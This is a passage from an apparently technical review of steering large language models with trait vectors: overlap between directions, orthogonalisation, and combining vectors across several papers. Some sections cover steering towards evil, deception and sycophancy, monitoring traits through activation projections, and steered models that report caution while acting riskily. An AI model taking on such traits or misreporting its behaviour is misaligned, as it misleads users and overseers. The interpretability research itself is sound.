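The results of this calculation are harder to interpret if the trait axes overlap, although the calculation does not assume that they are independent. In the table by Bhandari and colleagues, agreeableness and extraversion have a cosine of 0.25. If a model's neutral activations moved along agreeableness by the full length of the extraversion vector, c for extraversion would rise by 0.25, or 20 points in the example. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that trait directions can be correlated and that this makes comparisons between traits less clear. But in one theorem, about building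 new personas from the Big Five, they assume that the five directions are orthonormal (mutually orthogonal and of length one).

When they varied the questions put to Qwen-2.5-7B, its extraversion score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points by interpolation, compared with 15.3 when a judge scored open-ended answers directly. A stable score may not measure a separate trait, because five readings of one general desirability axis would be just as stable. The two methods can also give different scores for the same trait. Llama-3-8B scores 32 for neuroticism by interpolation and 12 by direct judging.

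Chen and colleagues used projections to monitor models and to predict the effects of training. They wrote system prompts ranging from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and Anthropic reports that the projection before the response predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) also found that projections rose linearly across five levels of trait instruction, though only weakly for hallucination. Chen and colleagues also projected training data onto the vectors. Fine-tuning on the real conversations that scored highest for a trait produced more of that trait than fine-tuning on random conversations, and fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring ones generally produced less.

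Anthropic's summary compares each projection only with its own trait. This shows that the projections are useful, but not whether the evil projection would have predicted sycophancy just as well. This matters because fine-tuning can change several traits together. In one Anthropic experiment, training a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate.

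Suppose that evil and sycophancy scores correlate at 0.8 across a set of fine-tuned models, and that the evil projection correlates at 0.9 with evil scores. Even if the projection responded only to evil, it would correlate with sycophancy at about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so a high cross-trait correlation would not prove that the projection mixes the two traits. To show that the projection is specific to evil, researchers would need to find that it predicts evil scores better than the sycophancy projection does and adds little to a prediction of sycophancy once evil scores are known.

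### Reading characters from their dialogue

Geng and colleagues tested their 385 trait directions on text very different from the answers used to build them. They collected quoted lines from 256 fictional characters, with at least 300 words per character, and excluded any character who had appeared in the extraction prompts. They ran the lines through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged the layer-20 activations for each character, and correlated the average with each trait direction. This gave each character 385 scores to compare with the human ratings of that character.

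The median correlation between the two profiles was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of characters. For the 195 traits whose relations to other traits best matched those in the human table, the median rose to 0.40. The lines contained almost no explicit trait words, so the readings could not simply have matched vocabulary. Where the profiles disagreed, Geng and colleagues found that the readings reflected how the character talks. For example, Little John's blunt lines produced cold and self-interested readings, although human raters see him as a warm companion.

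These correlations are good evidence that the directions carry over to new text, but weak evidence that they measure 385 separate traits. Each correlation is computed across the traits of one character. Two axes account for 59% of the variance among the directions, so a model that represented only how warm and how intellectual a character sounds could produce a fairly accurate profile on all 385 scales.

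Some of the agreement could also come from what all the characters have in common. Geng and colleagues did not subtract the average activation over all dialogue, so every model profile contains the same background pattern. If that pattern resembles the average human profile, most characters will show positive agreement even if the model profiles contain no information about individual characters. The permutation test cannot rule this out, because shuffling the traits also destroys the match between the background pattern and the average human profile. Comparing each model profile with the human ratings of a different character would show how much agreement remains when the characters don't match.

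A direct test of separation would correlate the readings for each trait with human ratings of every trait across the 256 characters, giving a 385 × 385 table. If the readings are separate, each trait's readings should correlate more strongly with the ratings of that trait than with those of other traits, apart from near-synonyms.

### Testing whether one reading ignores another trait

Natural text rarely varies one trait while holding the rest constant, so the cleanest tests use constructed text. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained probes to detect a model's impression of its user. They had three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters write user messages from single words and from every pairing of 131 warmth words with 104 competence words, such as "friendly and meticulous". Since each warmth word is paired with every competence word, a warmth probe cannot score well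 on the paired messages by detecting competence.

The best probes had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 75–90 out of 100 for warmth and 75–85 for competence. On 2,000 real user messages, the warmth and competence predictions were weakly correlated (−0.12 to −0.27), and Deas and McKeown conclude that the probes distinguish the two dimensions. However, inaccurate probes would also give weakly correlated predictions, and the probes' accuracy on these messages can't be checked because they have no warmth or competence labels. The predictions are related to the quality of the models' responses, so they are not pure noise. The probes use MLP outputs, not the residual stream. They also measure how the model represents the user, so the result may not extend to the model's own traits.

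Researchers can also use crossed text of this kind to measure how each reading responds to each trait. Even if two readings each mix warmth and honesty, researchers can combine them to recover both traits, just as they can get clean readouts from overlapping directions. The traits would be impossible to tell apart only if both readings responded to them in the same proportion, and hard to tell apart if the proportions were nearly the same and the readings were noisy.

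Probing can therefore show that a model's activations contain separate information about two traits in a given kind of text. Probes can succeed at this without orthogonal directions, so their success does not show that the directions are orthogonal. The result may not hold for other text or for another persona, under which probes can weaken. It also does not show that steering along one direction would leave the other trait's behaviour unchanged, since even directions that sort adjectives cleanly may not steer the trait they are used to detect.

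## Steering after the overlap between traits has been removed

When steering a model towards openness also makes it more agreeable, overlap between the two directions is an obvious possible cause. Researchers have therefore made trait directions orthogonal and steered again. In the fullest such experiment, on the Big Five, most of the side effects remained. A short calculation shows why this can happen, but weaknesses in the experiment could also explain the result.

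### Why a zero cosine does not guarantee separate effects

Write sⱼ(h) for the average score that a judge gives for trait j when the model generates text from the activation h. A small push along the direction for trait i changes this score by approximately

sⱼ(h + αvᵢ) − sⱼ(h) ≈ α gⱼ·vᵢ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the score, which gives how fast the score rises with each coordinate of the residual stream. It depends on everything after the push, including the later layers, the words the model picks and how the judge scores them. The direction vⱼ does not appear in the formula. Researchers compute vⱼ from differences between texts, and the gradient need not point the same way.

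Suppose v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and g₂ = (0.5, 1). Steering along v₁ then changes the score for trait 2 by 0.5α, half the effect of steering along v₂, even though the cosine between the two directions is zero.

Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0.5, 1). Adding α times the steering vector (1, −0.5) raises trait 1 by α and leaves trait 2 unchanged, while adding α times (0, 1) raises trait 2 by α and leaves trait 1 unchanged. The two steering vectors have a cosine of −0.45, so in this example, changing each trait independently requires vectors that are not orthogonal.

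Steering vectors have independent effects when each one is orthogonal to the gradients of the other traits' scores. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves a similar condition for linear classifiers on image embeddings. If changing other concepts never alters the prediction for one concept, that concept's classifier weights must be orthogonal to the other concepts' difference vectors. In the case the paper analyses, each difference vector is also parallel to its own classifier's weights, so the difference vectors are orthogonal to one another. Nobody has shown that each trait vector is parallel to the gradient of a judge's score for that trait.

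A stream with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for vectors that steer one of five traits without affecting the other four. Gao and colleagues place three concepts in a single plane, which leaves no room for such vectors, so steering one concept inevitably affects the others. The same limit applies to a model with more features than dimensions, so a steering vector can avoid affecting a chosen list of traits but not every other feature.

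The formula holds only for small pushes. A stronger push changes the gradient along the way, and steering one trait can alter how the model responds to another. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) studies directions that control whether a model refuses a request, and finds that orthogonality alone does not imply independence under intervention. It proposes a stricter standard, representational independence, which accounts for both linear and nonlinear effects. Roughly, two directions meet this standard if intervening on one leaves the other's role in the model undisturbed, so finding such directions requires interventions as well as cosines. A gradient-based search in the paper identified several refusal directions that are independent in this sense.

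### Nearly orthogonal vectors with a shared effect

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five steering vectors, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No pair has a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering one behaviour also changes others. The paper concludes that the five behaviours share one axis of agency, which does not correspond to any single direction in the activations.

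Vectors that are orthogonal to each other can still raise the same trait score. If the gradient of an agency score is made up of equal parts along five orthogonal vectors, each vector has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the gradient. Steering a small amount along any of the five then raises the score by the same amount.

The role vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate* provide a sharper test because the signs of their cosines can be compared with the signs of their effects. Steering towards a sceptic, a devil's advocate or a judge reduced the models' preference for sycophantic answers. The average reduction was 68% of that from a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. All the vectors had length one and were applied at the same strength within each model.

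To first order, a role vector with a cosine of 0.11 to the sycophancy vector can produce only 11% of that vector's effect through their overlap. This is roughly the upper limit in Qwen. In Gemma, the sycophancy vector points towards sycophancy and its cosines with the three role vectors are zero or positive, so any overlap should make the model slightly more sycophantic. The reduction in sycophancy must come from the rest of the role vectors.

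The evidence from Gemma is also more convincing because random vectors of the same length hardly affected its sycophancy. In Qwen, random vectors reduced sycophancy too, and the effects of the three role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Some of the shared effect in Qwen may therefore be a general response to any perturbation.

### Ways to remove an overlap

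Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation processes the directions in order. It keeps the first, then subtracts from each later direction its projections onto the directions already processed and rescales the result to length one. The outcome depends on the order, and directions late in the list can change a lot.

Löwdin orthogonalisation treats all the directions alike. If D is a matrix with one unit direction per row, DDᵀ is the table of their cosines, and the new directions are the rows of

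D′ = (DDᵀ)^(−1/2) D

Of all orthonormal sets, this one has the smallest total squared distance from the originals.

A third method, residualisation, subtracts from each direction its projection onto the space spanned by the original versions of all the others. The table applies the three methods to warmth at (1, 0) and agreeableness at (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6:

| Method | New warmth | New agreeableness | Cosine between them | Cosine of each with its original |
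|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt, warmth first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 and 0.80 |
| Gram–Schmidt, agreeableness first | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.80 and 1.00 |
| Löwdin | (0.95, −0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| Residualisation | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0.80 and 0.80 |

When two trait vectors are each residualised against the other, the resulting vectors still overlap. But each is orthogonal to the other trait's original direction, so steering with it doesn't change the activation's projection onto that direction.

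Researchers can also discourage overlap while training the directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does this for image classifiers by adding a penalty, ‖CCᵀ − I‖², where the rows of C are the concept directions. For directions of length one, the penalty is the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different directions. Weighting the penalty too heavily produces orthogonal directions that no longer match their concepts.

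None of these methods uses the gradients of the trait scores. Whether they reduce side effects is therefore an empirical question.

### The Big Five before and after orthogonalisation

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari and colleagues steered LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct with the original Big Five directions and five modified sets. The table gives their diagnostics for the Llama model. "Signal retained" appears to be the cosine between a modified direction and its original.

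| Set of directions | Largest remaining cosine | Signal retained |
|---|---|---|
| Löwdin with shrinkage, intended to leave some overlap | Below 10⁻⁸ | 0.83–0.94 |
| Gram–Schmidt | Below 10⁻⁸ | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Projection removed only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value | 0.466 | 0.63–1.00 |
| Half the projection removed for those pairs | 0.527 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Full Löwdin | Below 10⁻⁸ | 0.83–0.94 |

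For each set of directions, the model answered interview-style questions from the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, under positive and negative steering of equal strength. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect is the score under positive steering minus the score under negative steering, so it can range from −4 to 4. The next table compares the original directions with the full Löwdin set. Each cell gives the effect on the steered trait, followed by the largest effect on any other trait.

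| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, Löwdin | Ministral, original | Ministral, Löwdin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; −3.5 | 2.9; −3.0 | 3.3; 3.3 | 3.1; 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; −2.9 | 2.9; 2.6 | 2.2; −2.0 | 2.4; 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; −3.1 | 3.0; −2.5 | 3.1; 3.3 | 3.3; 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3; 2.8 | 3.7; −3.1 | 2.7; −3.3 | 2.8; −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; −3.1 | 3.2; −3.1 | 0.7; −1.2 | −0.1; −1.1 |

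Steering Llama towards openness with the original directions lowered neuroticism by 3.5 points, more than it raised openness. With orthonormal directions, steering raised openness by 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing geometric overlap does not make the traits behave independently.

Removing the overlap reduced the largest cross-trait effect in seven of the ten cases, left it unchanged in two and increased it in one. On average, this effect fell by 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral, while the effect on the steered trait hardly changed. Overlap may therefore explain a small part of the side effects.

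The two Löwdin sets give a rough idea of the noise because they are probably almost identical. The one with shrinkage was supposed to keep some overlap, but its diagnostics match those of the full version. In Llama, the two sets' results for steering extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism differ by up to 0.25 points, so changes of that size in a single cell mean little.

The largest effect on another trait also leaves out most of the data. Averaging all 20 cross-trait effects in Llama, without their signs, shows a difference between the two ways of reaching a cosine of zero:

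| Set of directions | Largest cosine | Mean effect on the steered trait | Mean effect on other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the projection removed | 0.53 | 2.97 | 2.27 |
| Full Löwdin | 0 | 3.14 | 2.18 |
| Gram–Schmidt | 0 | 2.99 | 1.61 |

In Ministral, the mean effects on other traits are 1.9, 1.7 and 1.6, in the same order. So two sets with equally small cosines can have quite different side effects, as the gradient formula predicts.

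After Gram–Schmidt, the effects of steering conscientiousness (−3.0) and extraversion (−3.1) in Llama were reversed. Bhandari and colleagues reject the method because they think it "destroys" the traits' meaning, but a flipped sign is a more likely cause. Gram–Schmidt itself cannot reverse a direction, because the vector left after the subtraction never has a negative dot product with the original. However, they computed it with a QR decomposition, and common software for that returns some vectors pointing backwards. A retained signal of exactly −1.00 is what the first vector would give if it were reversed but otherwise unchanged.

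The Gram–Schmidt vector for conscientiousness, with its sign restored, raises that trait by 3.0 and moves openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by no more than 0.22. It still lowers extraversion by 2.3. This result comes from one vector in one model, but it is more encouraging than the paper's summary suggests.

The judge also scored fluency from 1 to 5, and Bhandari and colleagues report that it fell under every method. For openness, the score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 under positive steering and from 3.8 to about 2.8 under negative steering. For extraversion, it fell from 4.9 to 3.8 under positive steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 under negative steering. The researchers infer that orthogonalisation removes shared components that the model needs for fluent text.

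The pattern does not fit this explanation well. For openness, removing half of a few large overlaps reduced fluency about as much as removing all overlap. The figures for the original directions also come from the group's 2025 paper, where steering openness in Llama had an effect of only 1.2 points, versus 3.1 in the new experiment. Stronger steering could therefore account for some of the fluency loss for openness. A fair comparison needs fluency scores for the original directions from the same run.

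### Other explanations for the remaining side effects

The vectors used to steer the model may not have been orthogonal. In the 2025 method, Bhandari and colleagues project the five directions onto their leading principal components before steering, and three components hold at least 93% of the variance. The new experiment also steers with projected vectors and uses the same subspace for every set.

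If the projection kept three components and came after the orthogonalisation, it would have brought the overlap back. Five vectors in three dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, and their root-mean-square cosine is at least

√((5/3 − 1) / 4) ≈ 0.41

The directions in the 2025 paper had a value of 0.42 before any removal. The new paper does not specify the number of components or the order of the two steps, so the cosines below 10⁻⁸ may be between vectors that were never injected into the model. Publishing the cosines between the injected vectors would settle this.

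Pooling over layers causes a related problem. Each direction is a weighted sum over many layers, but the researchers add it at only two, one chosen in advance for the trait and one chosen for the prompt. Pooled directions can have a cosine of zero even if the traits are strongly related at each layer, because overlaps of opposite sign cancel. Orthogonalising the pooled directions therefore does not guarantee that the model's own directions for those traits are orthogonal at the two steered layers.

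The scoring may also create side effects. One judge model scored all five traits, and the prompts in the 2025 paper list "positive affect" under extraversion and "negative affect" under neuroticism. If the new experiment used the same prompts, a more cheerful answer would raise the extraversion score and lower the neuroticism score, whichever trait the researchers were steering.

The numbers also suggest that the other traits had little chance to appear separately. The effects of steering openness are all multiples of 1/10, those for conscientiousness and agreeableness are almost all multiples of 1/9, and those for extraversion and neuroticism are multiples of 1/8. The 44-item Big Five Inventory has 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8 questions on these traits, in that order. The researchers therefore probably asked only the ten openness questions when they steered openness, and had the judge infer neuroticism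 from the same ten answers.

In an example from the 2025 paper, a model steered away from openness is asked about painting and answers that it sticks to what it knows and isn't good at trying new things. A judge could reasonably find this answer less open, less enthusiastic and less secure. Questions about stress would better test whether the model had become more neurotic, and a separate judge for each trait would reduce the chance that one overall impression affects every score.

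Big Five traits also correlate in people, so a model that imitates people may be right to change several at once, but the steering results do not match the human correlations well. If the traits vary equally across people, the correlations in the human baseline of *ActTraitBench* imply that a rise of 3.0 in extraversion should come with a fall of about 1.3 in neuroticism and a rise of about 1.2 in conscientiousness. With the Löwdin directions in Llama, neuroticism fell by 2.5 and conscientiousness fell by 0.4.

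Strong steering may also hide some of the benefit of orthogonalisation. An effect of 3 out of 4 means the scores are already near the ends of the scale, where a somewhat weaker push makes little difference. Repeating the experiment at several smaller values of α would show whether side effects fall more clearly when neither score is near its limit.

The conclusion may still be right despite these problems, and the gradient formula gives a good reason to expect it. But the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining side effect comes from the model's later layers and how much from the projection, the questions or the judge.

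### Earlier attempts on personality traits

Bhandari and colleagues had already tried strict orthogonalisation in the 2025 paper. They report a "substantial drop" in steering, which they attribute to poor retention of the individual traits, but give no figures. They then removed overlap only from pairs of trait directions with a cosine above 0.5.

This seems to conflict with the new results, in which full Löwdin orthogonalisation barely weakened the effects on the steered traits. The choice of orthogonalisation method may explain the difference. In the new diagnostics, Löwdin directions keep a cosine of at least 0.83 with the originals, while no Gram–Schmidt direction except the reversed one exceeds 0.63. If the 2025 paper used a sequential method like Gram–Schmidt, it could have turned some directions much further than necessary. This is a guess, because the paper describes its method only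 as a subspace projection.

The abstract of *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports a "geometry-behavior gap", in which Gram–Schmidt removed the geometric overlap but changed behaviour negligibly. But the Big Five vectors hardly needed changing. If every pair of five directions has a cosine of 0.1, which is typical for an effective rank of 97–99%, Gram–Schmidt turns the last direction by only 10 degrees and leaves the first unchanged. Steering with the new vectors should therefore give almost the same behaviour as before.

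The ad hoc collection of traits, with an effective rank of 85%, offers a better test. But even if five of its traits had pairwise cosines of 0.3, removing the overlap would turn the last direction by only 26 degrees. A negligible change is informative only if the original vectors had clear side effects, and the abstract gives no effect sizes. The finding is consistent with the Big Five experiment but adds little support for it.

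### Three components of empathy

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems. They divide empathy in replies to people seeking support into emotional reactions (expressing warmth or concern), interpretations (showing an understanding of the person's situation) and explorations (asking about it). A separate classifier, trained on human-labelled dialogues, scores each component from 0 to 2. They extract all three directions at layer 15 and steer there, using 200 posts per condition.

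Each direction is a difference in means between 100 replies that show the component and 100 that do not. The researchers then residualised each direction against the other two and restored its original length. The cosines in the three models were:

| Pair | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after | Mistral-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions and explorations | 0.08; 0.06 | 0.13; 0.03 | 0.09; 0.05 |
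| Reactions and interpretations | −0.29; 0.29 | −0.32; 0.30 | −0.25; 0.24 |
| Explorations and interpretations | −0.45; 0.45 | −0.46; 0.45 | −0.53; 0.53 |

The reversed signs result from the residualisation method and give no further information about the model, although Ha and colleagues attribute them to a substantial component that the three vectors share. Residualising two vectors against each other always turns their cosine c into −c. For three or more vectors, the new cosines can be calculated from the inverse of the original cosine matrix, and this calculation reproduces the values for Llama to within 0.01.

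Before residualisation, the signs of the cosines usually predicted the direction of side effects involving interpretations, but not their size. The sign was misleading for explorations and emotional reactions, the two most nearly orthogonal directions. Their cosine is slightly positive, but steering towards explorations lowered emotional reactions in all three models (by 0.225 in Llama, 0.015 in Qwen and 0.040 in Mistral). Ha and colleagues suggest that questions take up space in the reply that would otherwise go to expressions of concern. This competition for space happens in the text, so orthogonalising the vectors would not remove it.

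Residualisation weakened some of the intended effects in Llama:

| Component | Original effect | After residualisation | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | +0.080 | +0.105 | 131% |
| Explorations | +0.570 | +0.480 | 84% |
| Interpretations | +0.320 | +0.160 | 50% |

The 131% is probably noise, since the original effect ranged from 0.025 to 0.080 when the researchers changed only the random seed for generating text. The drop for interpretations seems more likely to be real, because the original effect there stayed between 0.32 and 0.41 in the same check.

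Part of this drop has a simple explanation. Removing a negative overlap means adding some of the other vector. For directions of length one in Llama, and before rescaling, the calculation is

new interpretations = interpretations + 0.26 × reactions + 0.43 × explorations

Steering towards reactions or explorations lowers the interpretation score in Llama, so these additions work against the intended effect. However, if the three original vectors are about equally long, the gradient formula predicts a drop only from 0.32 to about 0.30. The rest of the drop must come from noise or effects that the linear formula leaves out.

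The retention figures cover only the intended effects, so they do not show whether residualisation made steering more selective.

Ha and colleagues also found that an empathy score can change a great deal while the activations move little along its direction. Telling Qwen that it was a cynical person lowered its emotional-reactions score by 0.735. Yet across all the models and persona prompts, the cosine between the activations and the emotional-reactions direction never changed by more than 0.055. Together, the three empathy directions accounted for only about 3% of the squared length of the average shift caused by a persona. The score therefore probably depends on parts of the activation that none of the three directions covers, and orthogonalising the directions does not change those parts.

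Balancing the extraction text worked better than these results might suggest. In another experiment on Llama, Ha and colleagues chose the two groups of replies for each component so that both had the same mix of scores on the other two components. The cosine between reactions and interpretations moved from −0.395 to −0.124, and that between explorations and interpretations from −0.406 to −0.137. These two overlaps therefore came largely from how the components occurred together in the replies.

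Balanced text also reduced a side effect of steering towards explorations, which now lowered emotional reactions by 0.05 instead of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (0.005 to 0.135) just excludes zero. The intended effects did not change significantly. These results come from a single run on one model, but balancing the text removes unwanted content before the directions are extracted, whereas orthogonalisation can only rearrange what extraction has already mixed.

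## Steering with several directions at once

If two vectors each change only their own target, a researcher should be able to add them and get both effects. A cosine near zero between them does not guarantee this. An experiment on risk-taking provides the clearest case of near-orthogonal directions acting separately. Attempts to combine personality traits have had more mixed results.

### What a model reports and what it does

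Kocielnik and colleagues steered four models with their nine risk-taking directions and measured each model's behaviour and self-reports. For behaviour, they used two gambling tasks in which the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and loses by going too far. For self-reports, they used the 44-item Big Five Inventory, scored for a risk-taking profile, and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about willingness to do risky things. They ran the tasks and questionnaires separately, adding the same vector to the same middle layers in both.

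The researchers injected each vector with a positive and then a negative sign, and called the difference between the two results its swing. They counted a swing as an effect if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average swing of random vectors. The table gives the number of cells (combinations of method, model and test) that showed an effect, and the median swing in units of the same standard deviation.

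| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions (five methods) | 0 of 40; 0.4–0.7 | 31 of 40; 6.6–8.9 |
| The model's own choices (two methods) | 16 of 16; 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent; 1.8 |
| Task instructions (two methods) | 11 of 16; 6.2 | 24 of 32; 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |

Vectors built from trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. The result was the same with stronger steering, up to eight times the main setting. One of the five methods follows the persona-vector pipeline, so a personality vector that shifts questionnaire answers may not change behaviour.

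Task instructions seem to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such cues, including task wording and answer format, and removed them from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

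The own-choice vectors are also narrower than "risky behaviour", because a vector from one gambling task had only 7% as much effect on the other task as on its own. Each kind of vector worked best on inputs that resembled the text it was extracted from, so the experiment may have separated kinds of input more than saying from doing.

### Removing a direction from the vector or from the model

To test whether one group of directions depends on another, Kocielnik and colleagues used projection to remove a whole group. They removed it either from the steering vector before injecting it, as in residualisation, or from the model's hidden states (its activations at every layer and token) while it ran, as in directional ablation. Editing the steering vector shows whether its effect comes from overlap with the removed directions. Editing the hidden states also removes anything later layers write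 along those directions.

Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0, 0) and the direction to remove is (0, 1, 0). They are orthogonal, so removing the direction from the steering vector leaves the vector unchanged. But if steering causes a later layer to write (0, 1, 0), and this is what changes the answer, then removing that direction from the hidden states eliminates the effect.

Editing the vectors supports the view that reported and enacted risk have separate directions. The researchers removed the directions that move self-report before testing a vector's effect on behaviour, and vice versa. The edited own-choice vectors had 92% of their original effect on behaviour. The edited instruction vectors had 97% of their original effect on behaviour and 102% on self-report. This result was likely because the cosines were small. If 1% of a vector's squared length lies along the removed directions,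 the edited vector is still 99.5% as long. But the test does rule out that this small overlap caused most of the effect.

Editing the hidden states caused larger losses. The figures below are for removing other directions that move the same output:

| Steering vector | Output | Effect kept after editing the vector | Effect kept after editing the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Behaviour | 92% | 61% |
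| Own choices | Behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-taking | Self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles | Self-report | 76% | 32% |

Directions that are separate where the researchers inject them therefore seem to share some later processing. When the researchers removed the twelve cue directions from every hidden state, steering no longer changed self-report, but the unsteered answers changed too. This weakens the evidence, because editing every hidden state can also disrupt how a model produces answers.

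Removing one group at a time can also understate how much a vector's effect depends on the other groups. The vectors from descriptions of risk-taking kept 72% of their effect on self-report when the researchers removed the other groups one at a time, but only 7% when they removed all of them at once.

### Combining vectors with opposite signs

Kocielnik and colleagues then mixed a behaviour vector B, built from the model's own choices, with a self-report vector S, built from trait descriptions:

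v = (1 − β)B + sβS, scaled to length one

The weight β ran from 0.3 to 0.7, and s was 1 or −1. If B and S are orthogonal and β is 0.5, each contributes 71% of its full strength.

When the signs matched, 91% of the mixtures moved reported and enacted risk in the same direction. When the signs were opposite, 77% moved them in opposite directions, ranging from 69% to 89% across the four models. A model could therefore report more caution while taking more risk. These percentages reflect only the direction of each change, not its size.

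The researchers chose vectors that already had a strong effect on their own output and little on the other, so the result shows that selective vectors can be combined, but not that near-orthogonal vectors are always selective. Opposition was rarer when the behaviour vector, used alone, also moved self-report in the same direction as behaviour. Each extra standard deviation of this spillover predicted a rate 3.8 percentage points lower. Removing the geometric overlap between the vectors before combining them left the rates largely unchanged.

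Separate runs also made the task easier, because a questionnaire answer and a card choice never have to appear in the same reply, whereas two personality traits usually do.

### Adding personality vectors

Feng and colleagues tested vector arithmetic on the Big Five in Persona-Algebra, a part of their framework. They turned the items of the Big Five Inventory into scenarios, steered the model, and had GPT-4.1-mini score its answers from 1 to 5. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors gave high extraversion and high agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. These results do not show what happened to the other three Big Five traits.

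A more controlled experiment held the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the compassionate one. Feng and colleagues also report scores for the compassionate vector on its own, which allows a comparison that they do not make. All scores are out of 100, at layer 20:

| Coefficient of "compassionate" | Compassion, without "outgoing" | Compassion, with "outgoing" | Extraversion, with "outgoing" |
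|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 86.1 |

The values in the last column barely change. The compassionate vector changed agreeableness by about 5.3 points per unit and extraversion by 0.6, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the vectors are causally independent. The second row seems to further support this conclusion, since the outgoing vector raised extraversion from 45 to 85 and left compassion at 91.

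In the first row, by contrast, subtracting the compassionate vector lowered compassion by 19 points when used alone, but by only 5.7 points when the outgoing vector was also present. If the two experiments used the same questions, the outgoing vector cancelled most of the reduction.

A ceiling effect could explain this. The unsteered model already scores 91 for compassion, so a vector that also promotes compassion can barely raise the score. The side effect becomes visible only when something else pushes the score down. The two vectors may therefore appear independent only because the model is compassionate by default, and the experiment tests no other pair.

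In conversations, Feng and colleagues have the model set a coefficient from −2 to 2 for each Big Five dimension before every reply, and they steer with the weighted sum of the trait vectors. The steered replies won 73–91% of comparisons with unsteered replies. The sums are therefore useful, but a comparison with no steering cannot show whether each vector affected only its own trait. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, hardly changed, but the model set the coefficients near zero there, so the scores are little evidence about side effects.

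### Unequal lengths and opposed directions

The cosine between two vectors does determine how well their sum represents each of them. If both have length one and their cosine is c, their sum has a cosine with each of

√((1 + c) / 2)

If two steering vectors of unit length are added and the sum is rescaled to unit length, its component along each original vector is √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine similarity between the two. This component is 0.71 for orthogonal directions. For the tone directions that Ghasemi and colleagues extracted from Llama-3.2-3B, it is 0.85 for "casual" and "empathetic" (c = 0.46) but 0.52 for "concise" and "expert" (c = −0.45).

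Unequal vector lengths can cause a bigger problem. The largest length ratio among that model's personality vectors at layer 7 is 2.8. If two orthogonal vectors had this ratio, their sum would have a cosine of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter. Scaling the vectors to equal length fixes this, but opposed directions still partly cancel.

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, replaces addition with a rotation:

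1. For each trait, it takes the difference in means and a second axis that captures how individual pairs of examples vary around that difference. Together they span a plane.
2. It merges the planes of all the chosen traits into one subspace with an orthonormal basis.
3. At each new token, it projects the activation onto every trait direction. A trait with a positive projection needs no correction and gets a weight of zero. A trait with a negative projection gets a weight equal to the projection's size.
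4. It adds the trait directions with these weights and scales the sum to length one, which gives a target t.
5. It splits the activation h into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and turns the inside part to point along t:

h′ = ‖h_inside‖ t + h_outside

ORBIT changes only the part of the activation inside the subspace and preserves the activation's overall length. It repeats this before every attention and MLP step, and can add a small extra push for traits that remain weak.

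The basis of the subspace is orthogonal, but the trait directions keep their original cosines with each other. If "concise" and "expert" receive equal weights, the target is therefore as far from each as the plain sum of their unit vectors would be. The main differences from addition are that the weights adapt to each token and that a long vector cannot dominate the others.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy), with GPT-4o-mini scoring each target trait from 0 to 10. Unsteered models averaged 1.3 to 1.9. Each cell gives the mean score with addition, followed by the score with ORBIT:

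| Model | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.7; 4.0 | 2.5; 4.0 | 2.3; 3.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.9; 3.5 | 1.7; 3.4 | 1.8; 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2; 2.9 | 2.3; 3.4 | 2.2; 3.8 |

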